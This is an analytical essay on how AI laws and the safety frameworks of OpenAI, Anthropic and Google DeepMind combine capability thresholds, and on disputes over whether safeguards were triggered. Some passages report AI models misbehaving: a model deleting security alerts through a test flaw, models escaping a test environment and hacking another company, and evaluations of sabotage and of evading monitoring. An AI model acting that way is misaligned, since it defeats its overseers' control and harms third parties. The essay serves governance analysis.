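Model B's poor self-modification keeps it out of Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence but has no effect under any of these four laws. None of the four covers Model A, even though it is the best of the three invented models at cyberattacks, and no one has to justify leaving it out. The EU presumes that Model C poses systemic risk, although it doesn't reach the required level in any capability. Its developer could contest that presumption.

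### How courts read the lists

Most of these texts avoid the dispute in *Pulsifer v. United States* over what "and" means in a negative sentence. Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses "any of the following conditions", and SB 53 introduces its lists with "all of the following" or "any of the following", so a court has little to interpret. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model uses only "and", but the sentence is positive, so "and" would normally mean that every element is necessary.

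Exemptions carry the same risk. The EU guidelines avoid it by exempting a model if it "does not display significant generality or is not capable" of a wide range of tasks. If the Commission had written "and", a model that lacked only one of these traits would not have been exempt, and its developer would have had the same problem as Pulsifer.

If an American AI law contained such a sentence, a judge following the *Pulsifer* majority would look to the contents of the list. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a dissent that Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, preferred the ordinary meaning of "and". He also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The majority found no such doubt after reading the list in context. Lenity would probably matter little under SB 53, which relies on civil penalties, but it could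 matter a good deal under the Sanders-Casar bill, where a developer facing prison could argue that any unclear "and" or "or" should be read narrowly.

Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, and it usually considers a law's purpose as well as its words. That leaves some room to argue that a protein model is general-purpose. Until a case reaches the Court, the Commission will base its enforcement on its own guidelines, and a company whose model the guidelines exclude has no reason to bring a case.

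## How do AI companies' safety frameworks combine abilities?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all assess risk areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research separately. A model that reaches the threshold in one area needs that area's safeguards even if it is weak in the others, so the frameworks are any-of across areas. Within an area they are often all-of, usually because of a phrase such as "end-to-end" or "fully automate" and only sometimes because of an explicit "and". A company's choice of "and" or "or" can have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

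This arrangement can cover Model A, the hacking specialist that the frontier AI laws don't cover. The model's lack of breadth doesn't matter, although a gap in its hacking abilities still could.

The versions that appear to be in force in December 2026 are OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025), Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (April 2026) and Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced plans to revise its version, so it may soon be replaced.

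### Two routes to each cyber threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High in any area. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI must halt development, even if it plans no release, until it specifies safeguards that would meet a stricter standard.

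The two cyber thresholds in version 2 come to this:

High = removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by (automating end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets OR automating the discovery AND exploitation of useful vulnerabilities)

Critical = (finds AND builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention) OR (devises AND executes novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal)

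A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

The "or" matters most for specialized models. Model A is excellent at breaking into systems but can't plan a long operation, so it could reach Critical by the first route but not the second. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in September 2026, and its *Path to Astra* used the terms of the first route.

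The word "including" makes the two routes to High look like examples. A model that removed a different bottleneck, perhaps by tricking thousands of employees into revealing their passwords, might count as High without taking either route. The Critical threshold doesn't use "including" or a similar word, so only the routes it lists count.

Some of the adjectives also add conditions. Read literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws, which OpenAI can't have intended. "Novel" is a more serious limit, because a model that ran familiar attacks flawlessly against hardened targets would not be Critical by the second route. OpenAI says novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. That seems right for the worst single attack, though many ordinary attacks might do more damage in total.

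### Impact instead of a list of skills

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement doesn't list required abilities. A model reaches it if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Such an engineer has many skills, but because the threshold is defined by impact, a model might reach it without having them all. For example, a model that did only half of an engineer's job, at ten times the speed, might have the same impact. The threshold works like a compensatory exam rule, with speed making up for missing skills.

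The Critical threshold is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI also calls "fully automated AI R&D". A model meets it by either being a superhuman research-scientist agent or causing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

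OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the faster pace a lagging one. Joining them with "or" seems sensible, because a collection of uneven tools might speed up research fivefold without any of them counting as a superhuman scientist, and the faster pace alone would meet the definition. With "and", OpenAI would always have to wait several months for the lagging indicator before the definition was met.

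The Critical threshold for biology also has two routes. In the first, the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The model has to supply only what the expert lacks, because the expert can do the rest. In the second, the model uses laboratory tools to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle "without human intervention". A model that can't manage one of the steps doesn't reach the threshold by this route.

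### Getting onto the list

OpenAI uses its five-part all-of test to choose which areas to track. One condition is that the harm must be severe, which means it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Another is that the outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at the same scale and cost with tools available in about 2021.

"Measurable" is the most awkward of the five criteria, because an ability can fail it and still be just as dangerous. OpenAI keeps five further abilities in a lower tier of "research categories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging (underperforming on safety tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Version 1 of the framework grouped autonomy, replication and self-improvement in a single category. Version 2 separated them and gave only self-improvement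 its own thresholds, because OpenAI considered the threat models for the other two not mature enough.

OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication is a long all-of list. A model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, all without using abilities that OpenAI already tracks in another area. A model that spread by hacking into servers would presumably belong under cybersecurity instead. But if it could hack only poorly protected servers, it might also fall short of the High threshold for cybersecurity and so meet neither definition.

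Long-range autonomy has a mixed rule. OpenAI's potential response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend, if the model also has a High or Critical ability in any tracked area:

misalignment report = long-range autonomy AND (biology OR cybersecurity OR self-improvement at High or above)

Of the three High thresholds, only the cyber one requires safeguards against misalignment, which apply to large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, notes this and expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber one. The worry seems justified, because a model that was very good at research and deception but mediocre at hacking could be High for self-improvement without triggering those safeguards.

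OpenAI published a second list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU. The framework's risk tiers include harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked areas in the older document. Anthropic also deals with SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework. A regulator enforcing that law might therefore look at the compliance documents before the better-known thresholds.

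### Anthropic's changing threshold for AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times. The changes appear in the current policy's changelog and in the company's published notes on each version.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | Condition for AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None; autonomous replication and adaptation calls for stronger safeguards |
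| 2.0, October 2024 | Can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of AI |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Includes compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies that overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, must improve twice as fast |
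| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all the company's researchers, or doubling the pace with further acceleration likely |

Version 2.0 turned the replication trigger into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because Anthropic had concluded that replication at the level it first considered didn't require stronger safeguards. The new version also added the research threshold because automated research could make AI advance faster than the company could evaluate the risks.

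Under version 2.2, Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the existing thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were in place. As it became harder to rule out that a model could "fully automate" entry-level research, the company decided to publish sabotage risk reports for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it no longer had to rely only on its judgement that a model was below that threshold.

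Anthropic had a broader motive for the February 2026 rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The thresholds now determine both the plans and the recommendations.

Version 3.4 has this structure:

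automated AI research = (models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists AND research engineers, at no more than five times the cost) OR (progress doubles against two baselines AND automation is plausibly a substantial cause AND the trend seems likely to accelerate further)

The first route is a much harder version of "fully automate". The model must replace the company's "entire set" of researchers, including those who choose its research directions, not just a beginner. It must also do so at no more than five times their cost.

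The second route sets no requirements for individual skills, so a jagged model can meet it. But it contains an all-of condition on the baselines. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. The higher baseline therefore sets the required pace.

Doubling the rate of progress is also a stronger condition than doubling the total gain. In Anthropic's example, developers normally increase computing power threefold and the efficiency of their algorithms threefold, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the rate means fitting two such periods into one, which gives a factor of 81 (9 × 9) instead of 18. OpenAI's lagging indicator is still stricter about speed. Doubling the pace would cut a twenty-week improvement to ten weeks, while OpenAI's example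 requires four.

The July revision settled a dispute over whether to compare the pace of progress with its past rate or with what it would be without AI. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research but a chip shortage halves it, so overall progress continues at its old rate. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the existing trend might continue. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

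This reading makes sense if the main danger is that AI will advance too fast for anyone to respond, but less sense if the danger is that people no longer understand or control the research, because a chip shortage doesn't reduce the share of the research that models do. Anthropic's reading also leaves nothing in place of the former entry-level threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

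### What counts as a "highly capable" model?

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the future models and overall pace of progress it expected, not on its observations of current models. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the disclosure, found that the model didn't seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. The determination therefore depended on both the "or" between the two routes and the "or" in "observe or expect".

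That creates a problem for the policy's rule on external review. Anthropic must obtain a review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions keep readers from judging the company's conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the automated research threshold. But the second route depends on the pace of progress across many models, so it isn't clear which model, if any, has crossed the threshold. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 had not. On a literal reading, the company could meet the threshold without any of its models requiring a review.

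Anthropic uses the same term in two promises to delay development. It will delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it falls behind its competitors on safety and there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk.

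The condition on competitors is also an all-of rule, so it isn't met if even one company close to the frontier is careless. Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to. It may be right about careless rivals setting the pace, but its binding promises are least likely to apply when the industry is least safe.

### Thresholds that depend on a whole scenario

Some thresholds describe a complete path to harm instead of an ability. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. A model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it to complete the "end-to-end" design and deployment of a weapon that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Anthropic suggests that only hundreds of people have the necessary expertise.

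"End-to-end" is less restrictive here than in OpenAI's cyber thresholds because it applies to the team and the model together. If the team can already produce and release the weapon but can't design it, a model that only helps with design could meet the threshold. But if there is an essential step that neither the team nor the model can do, the threshold isn't met, however good the model is at the others.

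Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems combines abilities with the way people use them:

sabotage threshold = people rely heavily on the system AND it has extensive access to sensitive assets AND it has a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed work AND for subterfuge

Together, these must make it plausible that the system could sharply and irreversibly increase the chance of a later global catastrophe. One example in the policy is AI systems widely used at an AI company, which could manipulate how the company trains their successors.

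This all-of rule avoids some of the usual delay because its terms, "moderate" and "plausible", are much easier to meet than "fully" or "without human intervention". The developer can keep a system below the threshold by restricting its access to sensitive assets. That would be a loophole in a rule about dangerous knowledge, but here it reduces the danger because the system has fewer ways to commit sabotage.

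### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no extra precautions. Version 3.1 defines five of these and two lower *tracked capability levels* (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

| Level in version 3.1 | Condition, in shortened form |
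|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction (critical) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber (critical) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| AI research, acceleration (critical) | People have used it to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past |
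| AI research, automation (critical) | Can fully automate a research team's work at roughly comparable cost |
| Weapons of mass destruction (tracked) | Helps the same actors cause significant but not severe harm |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Joins the two abilities in the title |

Google defines each critical level as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. "Minimal" implies an all-of rule for each path, because an unnecessary ability wouldn't belong in the set. But there may be several paths, and if one requires A and B while another requires C and D, the complete rule is (A and B) or (C and D). Naming the abilities in each set would show which missing ones matter, but the levels mostly describe the resulting harm.

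The acceleration level has two elements, use and result. Both must already have happened, so a model that could greatly speed up research doesn't meet the level before anyone has used it for that purpose. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording allows an earlier decision. Google's automation level doesn't depend on past use, but it contains the same hidden conjunction as Anthropic's old entry-level threshold.

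Google's threshold also contains an ambiguous "any". The model must be able to automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI. This could mean every team, as in "she can beat any player in the club", so the threshold wouldn't be met if there were even one team whose work the model couldn't do. It could also mean at least one team, as in "tell me if she beats any player", so automating a single team's work would be enough. The first reading is more natural after "can", but the second would give a much earlier warning. Google could remove the ambiguity by writing "every team" or "at least one team".

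The level for stealth and situational awareness requires two abilities that are most worrying together. *Situational awareness* is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested, and *stealth* is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. A model with only situational awareness may recognise a test but be unable to hide what it does, while one with only stealth may not know when hiding would be useful. Requiring both is therefore easier to defend here than it would be for, say, hacking and biology.

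An earlier edition had two critical levels for this kind of risk. A model reached the first when it might be able to undermine human control, and the second when automated monitoring was no longer an adequate defence. Version 3.1 moved misalignment into the same domain as AI research and made stealth and situational awareness a tracked level.

Google also sets an *alert threshold* just below each critical level, to signal that a model may reach that level in the foreseeable future. Like any buffer, this threshold gives little warning when one weak skill can keep a model far below the critical level, as with automation.

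### How precise are the thresholds?

Independent reviewers have mostly found the frameworks vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the AI company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

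All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. SaferAI found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and that companies attached phrases such as "may consider" to major steps like pausing development. The scores involve judgement, cover companies' commitments but not how well they carry them out, and predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google, but the criticism of the wording still applies to much of the current text. For example, OpenAI defines "severe harm" with numbers but doesn't do the same for "reasonably hardened" targets or "many" critical systems, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and disagree about whether a model is High or Critical.

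*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new tracked levels as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Google itself therefore decides which reading of a phrase like "any team" to use.

A numerical threshold doesn't guarantee agreement either. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed AI progress accelerating by a factor of less than two, below the factor of two that its research threshold requires. Zinner recounts that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The calculated factor is only 1.5% below the threshold,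 and it's doubtful that anyone can measure the pace of AI progress that accurately.

Letting a company rely on its expectations makes an earlier trigger possible, but it leaves outsiders with even less information to check the decision against. Zinner notes that METR couldn't pass on Anthropic's forecasts for future models because of the company's redactions, and that the prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

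The main combinations are set out below. All come from current versions except the entry-level threshold, which Anthropic has replaced.

| Framework | Area | Explicit connective | Hidden conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2 | Cyber, High | "Or" between two routes | "End-to-end" |
| OpenAI 2 | Cyber, Critical | "Or" between two routes | "End-to-end", "without human intervention" |
| OpenAI 2 | Biology, Critical | "Or" between two routes | The full engineering or synthesis cycle |
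| OpenAI 2 | Self-improvement, Critical | "Or" between agent and pace | A superhuman research scientist |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Entry-level AI research | None | "Fully automate" |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Automated AI research | "Or" between routes, "and" within the second | "Fully substitute" for all researchers |
| Anthropic 3.4 | New weapons | None between abilities | "End-to-end", for team and model together |
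| Anthropic 3.4 | Sabotage | "And" between use, access and abilities | Carrying out sabotage with irreversible effects |
| Google 3.1 | AI research, automation | None | "Fully automate", and perhaps "any team" |
| Google 3.1 | Stealth and situational awareness | "And" in the title | Getting around oversight |

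## When has one missing ability kept a trigger from firing?

AI companies have sometimes withheld safeguards because a model seemed to lack one ability. OpenAI withheld its High rating for cybersecurity for this reason and, on another occasion, the safeguards against misalignment that go with that rating. For about a year, Anthropic relied on a similar gap to classify its models as below its threshold for automated AI research. The models may have lacked the ability each time, but the evidence for that was often weak.

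### OpenAI's cyber rating

Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the High cyber threshold by automating either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. OpenAI's assessment was stricter than this definition, and its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, explains why. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm by either route and found that every one required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery.

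OpenAI chose a test for each skill and made excellent results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The "or" in the framework had become an "and" in the assessment:

High as written = end-to-end automation OR (discovery AND exploitation of vulnerabilities)

High as assessed = at least (exploit discovery AND end-to-end automation AND consistency)

The change would matter for Model A, the hacking specialist. It might find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any person, which is enough to meet the written definition of High. But it scores only 40 for long autonomous work, so it would probably fail the end-to-end test and stay below that level.

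GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in December 2025 because it lacked consistency. OpenAI considered it its most capable cyber model to date, but argued that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with large-scale attacks. OpenAI also expected a model to cross the threshold soon. GPT-5.3-Codex followed seven weeks later and was the first model to pass all three tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

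| Skill | Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit discovery | Professional-level security puzzles | At least one success in 12 attempts | Same level | Same level |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | Success on a single attempt, averaged over three runs | 87% | 90% |
| End-to-end automation | Cyber range, a set of simulated networks | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

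Although GPT-5.3-Codex passed, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. It treated the model as High because it could no longer rule the rating out. The all-of rule therefore determined when OpenAI began taking precautions. Under the High rating, OpenAI monitored for risky cyber requests and required frequent users of the riskier abilities to verify their identity.

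### Was consistency really what changed?

The two models are hard to tell apart on the consistency test. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges three times each, so the difference of three percentage points between the models is about three extra successes in 102 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, and chance could easily explain the whole improvement. If OpenAI used a fixed pass mark, it was between 87% and 90%.

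The large improvement came on the cyber range, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts. A model that fails nine times out of ten will usually pass, so the test is a reasonable measure of best performance but a poor measure of consistency. OpenAI's observations of individual runs are more relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had seen reliably complete a scenario with unstable communications, which required a lot of patient trial and error.

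The improvement on the cyber range seems real, though the older model originally scored higher than 53%. In December, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 scenarios, or 73%. OpenAI then added four scenarios, and the model failed all of them, which lowered its score to 53%. One of its eight passes had also relied on an unintended weakness in the scenario. After OpenAI fixed the weakness, GPT-5.3-Codex failed that scenario. On the other ten original scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex passed seven and GPT-5.3-Codex passed all ten.

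A fixed percentage is difficult to use as a threshold when the scenarios change. OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released before either model, below High even though it passed 82% of the original eleven scenarios. That is slightly more than the 80% GPT-5.3-Codex scored on the harder set.

Outside testing gave more mixed results. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on three kinds of challenge and compared it with two models that OpenAI had not rated High.

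| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evasion of defences | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| CyScenarioBench | Not reported | None solved | None solved |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all three kinds of challenge. Small differences in score probably mean little, because the models ran in different software and Irregular's own result for GPT-5.2-Codex on network attacks had been 79% in December.

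The last row is harder to dismiss. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation under realistic constraints, which is close to what OpenAI meant by end-to-end automation. If OpenAI had tested that element with CyScenarioBench instead of its own cyber range, GPT-5.3-Codex would not have met the all-of rule and might have stayed below High.

OpenAI acknowledged that the puzzles cover isolated skills, that CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and that the simulated networks are tidier and less well defended than real ones. Because of these limits, it did not consider passing all three tests enough for a firm High rating. The limits are also a reason to doubt a failure on one test, because a narrow test can miss an ability that a model would show elsewhere.

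### Did an attacker need all three skills from the model?

OpenAI's study of past incidents is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't fully support the all-of rule. People carried out those attacks, and they and their tools together had the three skills that every attack needed. An AI model might not have to supply all three. For example, a criminal group that already runs consistent operations might need a model only to discover exploits.

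OpenAI could reply that such a group is still limited by its own people. The threshold concerns removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, and the company judged that whole campaigns are a better guide to the worst cyber risks than single actions. This is a fair argument for treating consistency as important but a weaker one for requiring it, because a model can remove one bottleneck without removing all of them, and the framework's second route seems to allow for that.

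Consistency was relevant to the harm, and GPT-5.2-Codex may well have lacked enough of it, but the published test barely distinguishes it from the model that had enough. The delay probably had little practical effect, because the next model triggered the safeguards within seven weeks and GPT-5.2-Codex already had some monitoring and training against misuse. The same all-of rule could have caused a much longer delay if progress on consistency had been slow.

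### A condition in another column

GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating immediately led to a dispute about a different missing ability. OpenAI's framework lists its thresholds in a table with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. Among the safeguards for a High cyber rating, the table calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", to the High standard illustrated in Appendix C.2.

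OpenAI didn't claim to have met that standard for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI's defence was that the model lacked *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The table mentions this ability only in the risk column, where the risk is that a model able to get past sandboxing (confinement to an isolated computer environment) or monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise OpenAI's ability to deal with every other risk. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, that it had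 meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that it would clarify this in a future version.

The two readings come to this:

OpenAI's reading: misalignment safeguards = High cyber AND long-range autonomy AND large-scale internal use

Critics' reading: misalignment safeguards = High cyber AND large-scale internal use

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, adopted the critics' reading. Within days of the release, it accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and so violating California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group also challenged the claim about autonomy. The group thought OpenAI couldn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the ability, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks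 autonomously. It also thought that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". It said that proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side of the dispute, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a company releases a model.

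### Which reading is better?

The text favours the critics. The safeguards column limits the duty to "large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could have added an autonomy condition there too, but it did not. OpenAI's reading also makes the item nearly redundant, because the framework's separate proposal for a misalignment report already covers models with both abilities. Justice Kagan raised a similar objection in *Pulsifer v. United States* to a reading that made part of a list redundant.

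OpenAI's case rests more on the rule's purpose. The safeguards column is labeled "guidelines", and under the framework the company is supposed to identify plausible ways harm could occur and choose safeguards to address them. If a model would need both abilities to cause the harm, the safeguards add little for a model with only one. The separate report proposal is also only a "potential response", so the cyber item could still add something firmer.

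The choice of reading mostly affects who has to prove what. Appendix C.2 lists claims that OpenAI can use to show that the risk from a misaligned model is low enough, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI could therefore have accepted the critics' reading and still argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was too weak at autonomous work to be dangerous. But the appendix suggests supporting that claim with evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously". OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark for AI agents. The lack of a good test therefore counts against OpenAI under the critics' reading but in its favour under its own.

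OpenAI also applied opposite standards of proof to the two abilities in the same system card.

| Ability | What OpenAI reported | How OpenAI treated it |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber ability | No definitive evidence that the model has it, but OpenAI can't rule it out | Present |
| Long-range autonomy | No evidence yet that the model has it, and no robust test for it | Absent |

When a trigger requires two abilities, the more lenient of the standards used to judge them can decide whether it fires. Under OpenAI's own reading of the framework, the safeguards would have applied if it had treated autonomy the way it treated cyber ability.

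### How strong was the evidence on autonomy?

The two findings are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI treated the model as High partly because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate end-to-end cyber operations. The framework's example of long-range autonomy is a model that carries out a cyberattack without human direction. The two abilities overlap a great deal, though long-range autonomy also includes deceiving people when the plan requires it.

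Other results in the system card suggest the model had at least some of the missing ability. OpenAI thought the model's cyber range results pointed to "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model still making new discoveries after tens of hours. In one simulated network, the model found a flaw in the test setup and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. Getting past monitoring is one of the abilities the misalignment safeguards are meant to address.

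Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was also better than earlier models and human experts at sabotaging AI research when told to. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do. It also found that the model had little inclination to deceive. However, Apollo's tasks were short, took place in a simple simulation, and didn't test whether the model could hide sabotage from realistic monitoring. The model could therefore have been good at sabotage over an hour and still have lost track of its aims over a week.

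In the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI again relied on the missing ability, reporting no evidence of long-range autonomy. It cited TerminalBench and added that, in its own use, similar models including GPT-5.3-Codex had shown limited coherence and had trouble sustaining a goal. OpenAI gave the same two kinds of evidence for GPT-5.5 in April. Observations of real work are probably better evidence than a benchmark of much shorter tasks, but they depend on what employees ask a model to do, and employees may not give a week-long project to a model they expect to lose track of it.

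In July 2026 two newer OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models reportedly operated independently for days. This closely resembles the danger described in the framework's risk column, where a model with both abilities gets past a sandbox. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now".

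The incident suggests that a company can't safely wait for proof of long-range autonomy before it starts building the safeguards. OpenAI had reported no evidence of the ability in GPT-5.5 only about three months before the incident. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because one of the models involved was two releases newer than GPT-5.4 and the other was even more capable.

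OpenAI announced in August that it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards across all stages of training, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a new framework was coming. The version with the disputed wording still appears to be in force in December. The legal question is also open. California's Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Nolan's July article discusses the dispute again but mentions no enforcement action.

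OpenAI has since asked California for a rule that would partly avoid the problem. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. As reported, that duty would apply whether or not anyone had shown that a model was autonomous.

Long-range autonomy was clearly relevant to the harm, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour is much less likely to copy itself out of a company or sabotage months of research. It is uncertain whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and OpenAI's measurement was poor by OpenAI's own account. The ability had no threshold of its own but was a required element of another trigger, so whether the safeguards applied depended on the least measurable part of the rule. South Korea's frontier rules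 may have a similar weakness in their "state of the art" criterion.

A company can also rely on a condition that its framework doesn't contain. Gallagher recounts that xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This in effect added "and is not a specialised coding model" to the rule. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on a computer than with one that only chats. Grok Code Fast 1 was clearly a coding model, but if Gallagher is right, that was a bad reason to exempt it.

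### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's 2025 threshold for entry-level AI research implicitly required a model to have every skill the job involves, so one gap was enough to keep a model below it. While models were weak, Anthropic could establish a gap from their failures on software tasks lasting two to eight hours. This evidence was fairly objective, but it became less useful as models improved, because passing the tasks doesn't show that a model can do the whole job. Once a model passes, Anthropic must look for some other gap. The abilities still in question are likely to be the hardest to test, such as noticing that a result looks wrong or choosing what to try next.

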